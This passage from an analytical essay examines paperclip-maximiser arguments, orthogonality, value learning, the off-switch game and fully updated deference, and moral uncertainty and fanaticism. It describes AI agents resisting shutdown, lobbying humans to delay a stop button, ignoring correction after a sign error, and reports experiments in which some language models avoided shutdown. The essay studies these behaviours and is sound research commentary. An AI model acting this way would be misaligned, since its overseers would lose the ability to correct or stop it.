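Because ethics is one of the relevant fields, a machine with superhuman general intelligence would reason about it better than any human, and Müller and Cannon think it would change its goal. They imagine an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't go on to realise that killing everyone is bad.

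Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To turn the world into paperclips, a machine only needs to be very good at achieving its goal. It can consider any thought that a human can, including the thought that killing everyone is bad, but it needn't accept every thought it considers. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a clever machine will see that killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. The machine can agree that killing everyone is bad if "bad" means "reduces the world's pleasure minus its suffering", and still pursue its goal.

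The maximiser could also reflect on its goal, but would normally refuse to change it, for the same reason it refused the pill. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the machine promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because more paperclips will exist if it does.

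The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. His answer is true by definition, so it can't show that a highly intelligent machine would keep a goal like making paperclips. Häggström concedes that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

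### What would have to be true for the maximiser to stop

Häggström then sets out three conditions that Müller and Cannon need, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. Distinguishing two senses of "intelligence" doesn't establish the last condition, which is the premise about motivation, since a machine could write the best book on ethics ever published and be no more motivated to follow ethics than to follow the rules of cricket.

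The blogger's 85 per cent covers only the first condition. If each of the other two also has an 85 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. Häggström, who doubts that all three hold, argues that the danger from AI remains as long as that probability is below 100 per cent.

Even if all three hold, the maximiser might not switch to anything humans would like. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine that follows it has strong reason to convert human bodies into hedonium, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and nearly everything else becomes hedonium. Müller and Cannon accept that the true morality might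 call for human extinction, but think it would then be odd to call extinction a "risk".

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An agent's final goal may change as the agent reflects, until the agent settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal. Under the Tall Order, it could settle on only one. In the middle position, it could settle on any of several goals, which might include human flourishing but not paperclips. That would be a structural difference between a human and a paperclip maximiser, but Caligula's goal might survive reflection too.

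## An optimiser that doubts its own goal

So far the paperclip maximiser has had no doubts about its goal. Its makers could instead have given it a list of possible goals and a probability for each. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent like this, which updates its probabilities when it receives new information. Researchers call this value learning. It might make a maximiser more like a person who wonders whether they are living the right way, and so easier to reason with, depending on which goals are on the list and what the agent can find out about them.

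### Acting on several utility functions

Call the utility functions on the list u1, u2 and so on. The agent has a credence in each, p1, p2 and so on, which is the probability it gives to that function being the right one. The credences add up to 1. To score an action a, the agent multiplies the action's expected utility under each function by its credence in that function, and adds the results:

EU(a) = p1 × u1(a) + p2 × u2(a) + …

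It then takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that it should make paperclips and 0.1 that it should make staples, and has enough wire for 100 units in total. A unit of the right kind is worth 1 and a unit of the wrong kind is worth nothing. If the agent makes x paperclips and 100 − x staples, the expected value is 0.9x + 0.1(100 − x) = 10 + 0.8x, which reaches its maximum of 90 when x is 100. So despite its doubt, the agent makes only paperclips, just as an ordinary paperclip maximiser would.

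It also behaves just like an agent that is certain that a paperclip is worth 0.9 and a staple 0.1. Any agent that can learn nothing more about its goal can replace its range of possible goals with their average and do exactly the same things, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls well known. The uncertain agent would hedge a little if each extra unit were worth less than the one before. If value grew with the square root of the number of units, it would make about 99 paperclips and one staple, but so would an agent that was certain of the same weighted sum.

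### Paying to find out

Doubt changes what the agent does when it can get evidence about its goal. Suppose it can use up 5 units of wire to find out for certain whether it should make paperclips or staples. If it inquires, it puts the remaining 95 units into the right product and gets 95 either way, which is better than the 90 it expects from acting at once.

| Credence in paperclips | Expected value of acting at once | Value of inquiring first |
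|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 95 |

Above a credence of 0.95, the agent stops inquiring. At 0.99 it still has some doubt and could still find the answer, but it makes paperclips without checking. In one case in a hundred, it will turn all its wire into things that are worthless by the correct standard. It accepts that risk because it expects to lose more by inquiring than it would gain.

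None of this helps people. An agent that discovers it should be making staples will melt down a town for wire as readily as one that discovers it should be making paperclips. Further evidence can't correct this, because a goal that starts with a credence of zero, as people's welfare does here, stays at zero however the agent updates. If the inhabitants pleaded for their lives, the agent would consider only whether their pleas made staples more likely to be the right goal.

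Suppose the makers do put human welfare on the list, with a credence of 0.01 against 0.99 for paperclips. Whether this protects the town depends on how they scale the two utility functions. If melting the town down yields 100 on the paperclip scale and loses 50 on the welfare scale, the agent compares 0.99 × 100 = 99 with 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and melts it down. If every number in the welfare function were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would be 500 and the agent would spare the town. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the choices of an agent that has only that function, as in the lever example, but it can reverse the choices of an agent that is unsure between two.

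Nothing about paperclips or people determines which scale is correct, so the makers have to choose an exchange rate, knowingly or not. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that more complicated ways of combining objectives, such as voting systems, have a version of the same problem. One of his suggestions is a system that sometimes leaves two outcomes unranked. It would then need another way to choose what to do, such as asking a person, doing nothing or choosing at random, and he finds none of these ideal. People who try to weigh rival moral theories have a similar difficulty.

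### Doubt about what counts as a paperclip

An agent might be sure that it should make paperclips but unsure what counts as one. Suppose it can make 100 steel clips or 200 plastic ones, and has a credence of 0.6 that plastic ones count. Steel clips give it 100 paperclips for certain, and plastic clips give it an expected 0.6 × 200 = 120, so it makes plastic ones. If it could learn the answer first, it would expect 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160, so it has reason to investigate.

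The optimiser could examine its own code, ask its makers or look in a dictionary, and these might give different answers. If its utility function specifies which to follow, it can settle the question by investigation, much as the pebble-sorters could settle whether a heap of 1957 pebbles is correct by factorising the number. Otherwise, there may be nothing to discover, and the optimiser will act on a weighted sum again.

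A related problem is that makers may not know how to specify paperclips. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 blog post, reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Yudkowsky says that developers could train a system to make a webcam's picture match some pattern, but they don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. A convincing photograph might be enough to meet the goal of a system trained this way.

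Doubts like these, about what counts as a paperclip, can make an agent study plastics or semantics for a long time, but they don't lead it to wonder whether paperclips matter.

### A goal that nobody intended

Suppose the maximiser reads its makers' records and learns that they wanted it to run an office-supplies firm for the benefit of the staff and customers, but a programming error made paperclips its only aim. It now knows that its utility function is not the one its designers intended. But it chooses actions by how many paperclips they lead to, and the discovery doesn't change those numbers. It has mainly learned that its makers will probably try to correct it.

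People have made a similar discovery about themselves. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to more surviving offspring. People who learn this don't usually decide to have as many children as possible, and many use contraception. They take the theory as an explanation of why they love their partners, not as an instruction. The comparison is loose, because evolution has no intentions. Some philosophers argue that the evolutionary origin of human values is a reason to distrust those values, but they don't propose adopting evolution's "goal" instead.

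Most people would also be glad that some agents don't do what their designers intended. The machine that relieves prisoners' pain was meant to torture them, but an engineer typed the wrong sign. If an agent should change its values whenever they depart from its designer's intention, this machine ought to start torturing. So the error in the paperclip maximiser's code can't by itself establish a principled difference between its values and a human's. A human who says that the maximiser ought to do what its makers wanted is assuming that they wanted something good.

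An AI behaves differently if its utility function refers to what its makers want. The blog post on CHAI compares this to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written on a piece of paper in a locked box. The AI guesses that the word is "paperclips" and starts making them. If its programmer says the word is actually "staples", the AI switches. It differs from a paperclip maximiser in its goal, not its modesty, and the programmer's remarks are evidence about how to achieve that goal.

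This works only if what people say reveals the goal rather than creating it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop production, and after that it loses 2 points for each one. Electric cars always earn 1 point. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it after the sixth step.

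The agent obeyed the button, switching to electric cars as soon as people pressed it. But whenever it could lobby, it lobbied to delay the press. It loses 2 points by giving up a petrol car to lobby, but gains 10 points for each step of delay, before any discounting of the future, because ten cars earn 2 points each instead of 1. The agent stopped lobbying when Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, and lobbied for an earlier press when he raised it to 3.

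Pressing the button changes which cars are worth making for this agent, whereas a correction changes only what the agent with the locked box believes. The words on the paper are the same whether or not the second agent hears about them, so it has no motive to silence the programmer unless it expects to be misled.

### Keeping a goal and trading it away

The maximiser refused the pill that would make it care about people because it judged the change by the goal it already had. Nearly everyone would likewise refuse a pill that made them love paperclips and nothing else. They would be perfectly satisfied afterwards and never miss their family, but they would refuse because they foresee their children going hungry. So the maximiser's refusal doesn't show that it is more closed-minded than a human.

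Doubt changes this less than one might expect. The agent with a credence of 0.9 in paperclips would refuse a pill that made it pursue only staples, because pursuing staples has an expected value of 10, compared with 90 for paperclips. It would trade as much as 10 units of wire for a pill that made it pursue whichever goal was correct. This second pill would not change its underlying aim, which was always to pursue the correct goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that an agent can want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, and keep the same utility function when someone proves the conjecture.

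The doubting agent would resist a change to its list of possible goals or to the rules by which it updates its credences. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that such an agent has the same incentive to protect its list as an ordinary maximiser has to protect its single goal. If the list contained paperclips and staples, the agent would see anyone trying to add human welfare as diverting wire from both.

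Miller and colleagues also describe a maximiser that does change its utility function. An AI that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was powerful. So it rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. As an illustration, suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips without the change, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make 400 with it. The change then raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 360, which is an improvement by the AI's original goal.

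Later the AI gives human flourishing a third of the weight in its values, because people it doesn't care about have reason to fear it. It also simplifies its code so that others can check what it wants. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have left to turn it back into a paperclip maximiser.

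Three conditions will usually have to hold for such a change:

- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts the new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the world would fail the second condition and keep its goal. An AI with a few powerful rivals would change its goal somewhat. Miller and colleagues think that in fierce competition among many equals, every agent might give up nearly all of its original goal and end up wanting much the same things as the rest. They present this as an exception to the orthogonality thesis, since an agent's final goal would depend on its intelligence and surroundings.

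The AI in the story comes to care about people sincerely, which is more than most arguments with a maximiser could achieve. But it gives up part of its goal because its old utility function favours the trade, not because it discovers that paperclips are unimportant. A human could make the same kind of trade in reverse. If a maximiser credibly offered to spare humanity in return, a parent might well take half a dose of the paperclip pill, but that wouldn't mean the parent had learned the true value of paperclips.

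### The off-switch game

Value uncertainty has a practical attraction for AI researchers, because a machine that thinks it may be wrong might let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a game between a human and a robot. The robot's aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It is considering an action that would be worth some unknown amount, U, to the human, and it has three options:

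- It can act at once, bypassing the human's control. This is worth U.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, they will stop the action if it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Because waiting has the higher expected value, the robot leaves its off switch alone.

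Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses expected utility by waiting for a rational human to decide, and strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive, so this is an instance of a general result in decision theory, that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility.

Real people make mistakes, and if the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 8 − 12e, so the robot will wait only if e is below one third. If the robot is instead certain that U is 10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so it will bypass any human who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates people's preferences from messages they send. The robot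 never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Uncertainty about its goal isn't always enough reason for a robot to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also calculate that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, because it holds back from actions that people would have welcomed. The loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

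The paperclip maximiser differs from the robot in this game because it doesn't aim to satisfy anyone's preferences. Even if it were unsure whether to make paperclips or staples, it wouldn't wait for the human. A human would switch it off whether it was about to fill the world with paperclips or with staples, so it couldn't learn from the human's choice which to make. The human would matter to it only as a possible cause of shutdown.

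### Fully updated deference

Even a robot that learns from people may stop deferring to them. Arbital describes an AI that thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be correct. The AI begins to favour the first and acts on it. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, the AI takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong, and now assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of the other two.

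Suppose the AI could score 100 on the correct function by pursuing it, and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so that guessing or splitting its efforts has an expected value of 50. Suppose also that people, left to do what they want, would score 60 on the correct function, whichever it is. The AI should then let them shut it down, even though it would be much better than people at pursuing either function if it knew which to pursue.

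But it could also avoid shutdown, find out which function is correct and then pursue it. If finding out lowers the value it achieves from 100 to 95, the AI still does better by resisting, and an AI that could foresee this would begin to resist before it had learned anything. This is the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers only while people know something that it doesn't, and it can usually learn what they know without letting them switch it off.

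Making the AI believe that it can never learn which function is correct would not solve the problem, because it has a reason to defer only if it thinks people's behaviour is connected with the correct function. If that connection exists, the AI can learn by watching people. Otherwise, letting them take over is no better than acting on the weighted sum.

The blog post on CHAI illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down, because a universe run by humans would at least contain a lot of the right colour. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is, and they say red. It then kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about its goal and cared about a human preference, but every goal it considered was a universe of paperclips.

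Russell replied that this AI is completely certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its makers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that a small error might not matter much, because an AI whose goal allowed people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had would probably still do far better for them than they could do unaided. He also pointed out that watching and waiting is an action too, and may get in people's way. Unless waiting is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot in the off-switch game should ask before doing that as well.

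Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence worth collecting. The agent that stops inquiring at a credence above 0.95 is an example. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the AI with an average goal far from human values by the time it stops deferring.

Russell's last point is a good one, but it assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

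On the main point, the two mostly make different assumptions. If the correct goal is on the list and the AI learns well, people lose little when it stops deferring, because by then it wants what they want. If the list omits the correct goal, people badly need the off switch, and the AI's doubt won't preserve it. The game can't show whether makers can write a good enough list, which is an engineering question.

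In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a case in which a single wrong sign makes a robot disregard human advice. The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has turned a minus sign in the robot's reward calculation into a plus, in which case the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises.

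The robot is unsure what the human wants, but both of its hypotheses favour the same choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot has the error and the action really is disastrous. The human loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average from these cases, more than the human can gain from all the others. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

### Deference that does not rest on doubt

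Carey found that the human can expect to do better if the makers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, instead of letting it decide. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. The human then gets 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the human can give the order if it can find a way to, and then the human can again expect a loss.

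An agent could also want to comply when someone asks it to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes his dog dropping something disgusting when told to. Thorstad distinguishes the dog's unconditional preference for eating it from a conditional preference for dropping it if his owner asks. The dog can have both preferences without doubting how good the thing tastes.

Thorstad also questions the usual argument that AI systems will resist shutdown, which is that an agent can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. He points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that surviving may help with one of them and hinder another. The objection doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which by definition has only one final goal, but it does suggest that the maximiser is a poor guide to agents with several.

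The experiments Thorstad reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models it tested by explaining how to comply. Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm and that one experiment can't support broad conclusions. The improvement seems to have come from clearer instructions rather than from any doubt about whether solving maths problems was worthwhile.

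In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic warns that training methods are still imperfect and that any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to find and correct such faults. "Mistaken" here mainly means different from what Anthropic intended, since training may not have produced the model it was aiming for. "Harmful" adds a further standard, because a model could match its makers' intentions exactly and still do harm.

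Under the constitution, this commitment is also meant not to depend on Claude being unsure of its own judgement. If training produces such a commitment, it would last beyond the point at which a fully updated agent stops deferring. But the model has to care about the commitment, since a paperclip maximiser could read the same document, agree that its training had gone wrong and continue making paperclips.

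## A human who doubts human values

In an online discussion about morality, one participant asked whether a paperclip maximiser is a moral realist. Another answered that it might or might not be, because what an agent cares about doesn't logically limit its views on the nature of morality. The first then asked why people need metaethics if a maximiser can do without it, and wondered whether the difference is just that people can't see everything in their own minds.

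According to the reply, several things trouble humans more than they trouble the maximiser: individuals are unsure what is right, they change their views, they disagree with each other, and their values are complicated. Someone else added that making a moral decision can feel like following a treasure map towards something outside oneself, quite unlike looking up a number. That feeling may be why people suspect that there is something out there to find.

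### Where the doubt comes from

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows this but still isn't sure whether she has to give up the meal, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. More facts about bed nets wouldn't resolve her doubt, whereas a paperclip maximiser with £20 would only need to know which purchase led to more paperclips.

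People can also be wrong about what their own values imply. Yudkowsky describes several ways this can happen in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, his reply to Chappell's objection about Bob and Sally. Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, may have false beliefs about what a foetus can perceive. He may have settled on a rule about who counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't influence him, without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the arguments. Or he may think that God's word determines what is right, an idea he would drop if he understood the world better.

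A maximiser can make the first of these mistakes, since it can have false beliefs about the world. The others require a gap between the values an agent reports and the values it would have on reflection. Yudkowsky compares human morality to a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, with six states and two symbols. Its specification is very short, but it writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops, which nobody could guess from the specification. Worley (2018) adds in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that people may not know the extent of their own values, and that those values may conflict.

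In the online discussion, one participant pointed out that anyone could open the file containing the maximiser's utility function and read it. Another replied that this wouldn't persuade any reader that paperclips are worth making. Similarly, a perfect description of human values, if anyone ever produces one, would end a lot of human doubt about what people care about, but it wouldn't persuade a maximiser to adopt those values.

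The need for metaethics is a real difference between the two agents, but only a structural one. If doubt gave an agent's values more authority, an optimiser unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would have better values than one that was sure about paperclips. A torturer who sometimes wondered whether to commit arson instead would also have better values than a nurse who had never questioned kindness.

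Human doubt is at least more open-ended than that optimiser's. The optimiser can never adopt a goal to which it assigns zero credence, whereas a person can start to care about something they had never considered, such as whether fish suffer. People come to improve by their own later standards in this way, but they could also end up maximising bricks, as Carlsmith feared, so open-endedness is an advantage only if the changes are good.

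### Whether doubt gives paperclips some weight

A person might respond to doubt by ignoring it and doing whatever is most likely to be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains the problem with this policy using a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will nearly cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, A has an expected utility of 90, and B and C each have one of 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

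Alice's choice is similar. If she thinks the meal is only slightly more likely to be fine than seriously wrong, she has some reason to buy the nets. Some philosophers deny that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about drugs. But someone who accepts the comparison for Alice needs a reason not to extend it to stranger possibilities, such as that paperclips matter.

She could try giving that possibility a credence of zero. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a credence of zero commits a person to saying that no evidence could ever change it, and they can easily imagine evidence for moral views they reject. For example, all their intellectual peers might adopt such a view after long reflection, or God might endorse it. They have in mind views with a serious following among philosophers, but similar evidence is imaginable for the view that paperclips are valuable.

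Suppose a human has a credence of 10^-6, or one in a million, that a paperclip matters a thousandth as much as a human life. If she adds up possible values weighted by credence, as the doubting optimiser did, each paperclip is worth 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9 lives. The three paperclips at stake in the game over substance S are worth 3 × 10^-9 lives, which she can ignore. Häggström's mountain of 10^17 paperclips is worth 100 million lives. And 10^30 paperclips, which at a gram each would weigh about half as much as Jupiter, are worth 10^21 lives, more than 100 billion times the number of people alive today.

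A maximiser can have the same doubt in reverse. Suppose it has a credence of 10^-6 that a life matters as much as a thousand paperclips.

| | Human | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the other's values | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Weight this gives them | A paperclip counts as 10^-9 lives | A life counts as 10^-3 paperclips |
| 8 billion people | 8 × 10^9 lives | 8 × 10^6 paperclips |
| 10^30 paperclips | 10^21 lives | 10^30 paperclips |
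| Choice between the two | Paperclips | Paperclips |

Both agents are almost certain of their own values and use the same exchange rate, but the human gives in and the maximiser doesn't. The difference arises because there could be far more paperclips than people, not because of any merit in paperclips. Each agent's decision depends on how much would be at stake if the other's values were right. If the maximiser instead had a credence of 10^-6 that each life matters as much as 10^30 paperclips, eight billion people would count as 8 × 10^33 paperclips and it would spare them.

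The meaning of the human's one-in-a-million probability also depends on her metaethics. If she is a realist, it is the chance that paperclips matter whatever anyone thinks of them. If she thinks what she should do depends on her idealised values, it is the chance that she would care about paperclips after ideal reflection. She knows much more about her own tastes than about mind-independent values, so she might reasonably set the second probability far lower. Even if she made it a billion times smaller, 10^30 paperclips would still be worth a trillion lives.

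### Fanaticism

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It arises when a view that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines what they do, because so much would be at stake if it were true. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, which recommends the lie, and gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If he treats lying as infinitely wrong on that view, its expected value is minus infinity, so he lets the ten people die.

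The problem gets worse if Doug also has a tiny credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues argue that in real life every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong. The expected value of each option is then undefined, so the method can't be used to choose between them.

Their main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality, where they know of no wholly satisfactory solution either. For example, anyone who thinks there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven for churchgoers faces it. This is fair as a defence of weighing moral views by credence, since the rival methods of handling ordinary uncertainty are no better off, but it leaves open what the human should do about the paperclips.

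A common remedy is to put an upper limit on value. If all the paperclips that could ever exist were worth at most a thousand lives, then with a credence of 10^-6 she would value them at no more than a thousandth of a life. MacAskill and colleagues object that such limits make decisions depend oddly on past events and lead to bizarre recommendations when total value is already near the limit.

### The chance that paperclips are bad

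A simpler reply is that if the human thinks paperclips might be good, she should also think they might be bad. If she has a credence of 10^-6 that each paperclip is as bad as a thousandth of a death, the expected harm cancels the expected good, and 10^30 paperclips have an expected value of zero.

But the cancellation has to be nearly perfect. If she thinks it even 1 per cent more likely that paperclips are good than that they are bad, the difference is worth 10^-11 lives per paperclip, or 10^19 lives for 10^30 paperclips. The two credences have to agree to within about eight parts in a trillion to keep that many paperclips from outweighing everyone alive today.

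Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, but the human might not be estimating. If she has no evidence about whether paperclips are good or bad, she can treat the two as equally likely, just as she can call a coin fair without tossing it a trillion times. This reply fails as soon as she gets even slight evidence, and a very intelligent agent that devotes itself to paperclips might look like evidence.

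She also has as much reason to think that staples, thimbles or grains of sand matter as that paperclips do. If small objects might each matter a thousandth as much as a life, she should make whichever kind she can make the most of from the available material. That would probably be something much smaller than a paperclip, perhaps Yudkowsky's tiny molecular shape. So even if the sum is right, it probably favours making some smaller object instead of paperclips.

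### Scales, medians and parliaments

The sum also assumes that the value of a paperclip on one view can be compared with the value of a life on another. If the rival view is that only paperclips matter, it gives lives no value, so the figure of a thousandth can't come from that view. Someone has to choose the exchange rate, as the makers of the doubting optimiser did.

When two moral theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling them so that their scores for the options have the same variance, a measure of spread. Suppose that the human can either keep eight billion people alive or make 10^30 paperclips. These options score 8 × 10^9 and 0 on her own view, and 0 and 10^30 on the paperclip view. After rescaling to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores are +1 and −1 on her own view, and −1 and +1 on the paperclip view. If she has a credence of 10^-6 in the paperclip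 view, keeping people alive has an expected score of 0.999998, even if the other option would make more paperclips.

By the same reasoning, a maximiser with the same small credence in human values would make the paperclips. Rescaling stops each agent's small doubts from overruling its main convictions, so each does what it would have done without the doubts.

But MacAskill and colleagues recommend this only for theories that can't be compared, and the human's original doubt was about a view on which lives and paperclips both matter, which sets its own exchange rate between them. If that view gives a life the same value as her present view does, the two views share a scale and the figure of 10^21 lives applies again.

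They suggest a way out for Doug that the human could copy. Doug has assumed that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about how much a life matters. If they instead agree about how much a lie matters, saving a life matters immensely more under utilitarianism than he had thought. If he gives this version at least one ninety-ninth as much credence as he gives absolutism, he should tell the lie. Similarly, the human could add a credence of 10^-6 that each life matters 10^18 times as much as she had assumed. Eight billion people would then count as 8 × 10^21 lives in expectation and outweigh the paperclips. This is not very reassuring, because she has protected people only by imagining a bigger number.

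Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, want to stop weighing views in this way. Their example is a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand room, behind a closed door. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian view that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a duty-based view that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are:

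- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot enters the right room, although it is 99 per cent sure of a view that favours the left one. Szabo and colleagues don't think rescaling solves this, because the large numbers are part of what the duty-based view claims. People who believe in an absolute ban on torture, for example, think more is at stake than their opponents do.

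Szabo and colleagues propose two other methods. One drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest. The other picks the option with the highest median score, with each view weighted by its credence. Under the second method, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, so the robot goes left. They prove that choosing by expected score is as fanatical as a method can be, by their definition. They also prove that choosing by the median isn't fanatical at all, so a view with a credence of one in a million could never decide the matter for a human who used it.

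The median also has a drawback. When there are only two views, a credence of 49 per cent has no more influence than a credence of one in a million. If someone is 51 per cent sure that animals' suffering doesn't matter and 49 per cent sure that it matters a great deal, using the median means ignoring that suffering. Most people would want a method that ignores paperclips but still gives weight to animals' suffering.

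Bostrom and Toby Ord developed another proposal, an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote. In a parliament of a million members, one would represent paperclips. This delegate couldn't outvote the others, however many paperclips were at stake, but could trade its vote on a close question for a small favour, such as a rule against throwing paperclips away. The animals' delegates, with nearly half the seats, would get far more. This seems closer to what a sensible doubter would do, but the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and someone has to choose those rules using the values they already have.

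### The maximiser's conviction as evidence

If the human thinks paperclips are equally likely to be good or bad only because she has no evidence, it matters whether the maximiser's conviction is evidence. People usually think they should be less sure of an answer when someone equally clever and well informed reaches a different one. MacAskill and colleagues reason this way about morality. They argue against dismissing absolutism partly because thinkers like Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held it. A paperclip maximiser could be much cleverer than Kant, so by the same reasoning its conviction might be evidence that paperclips are good.

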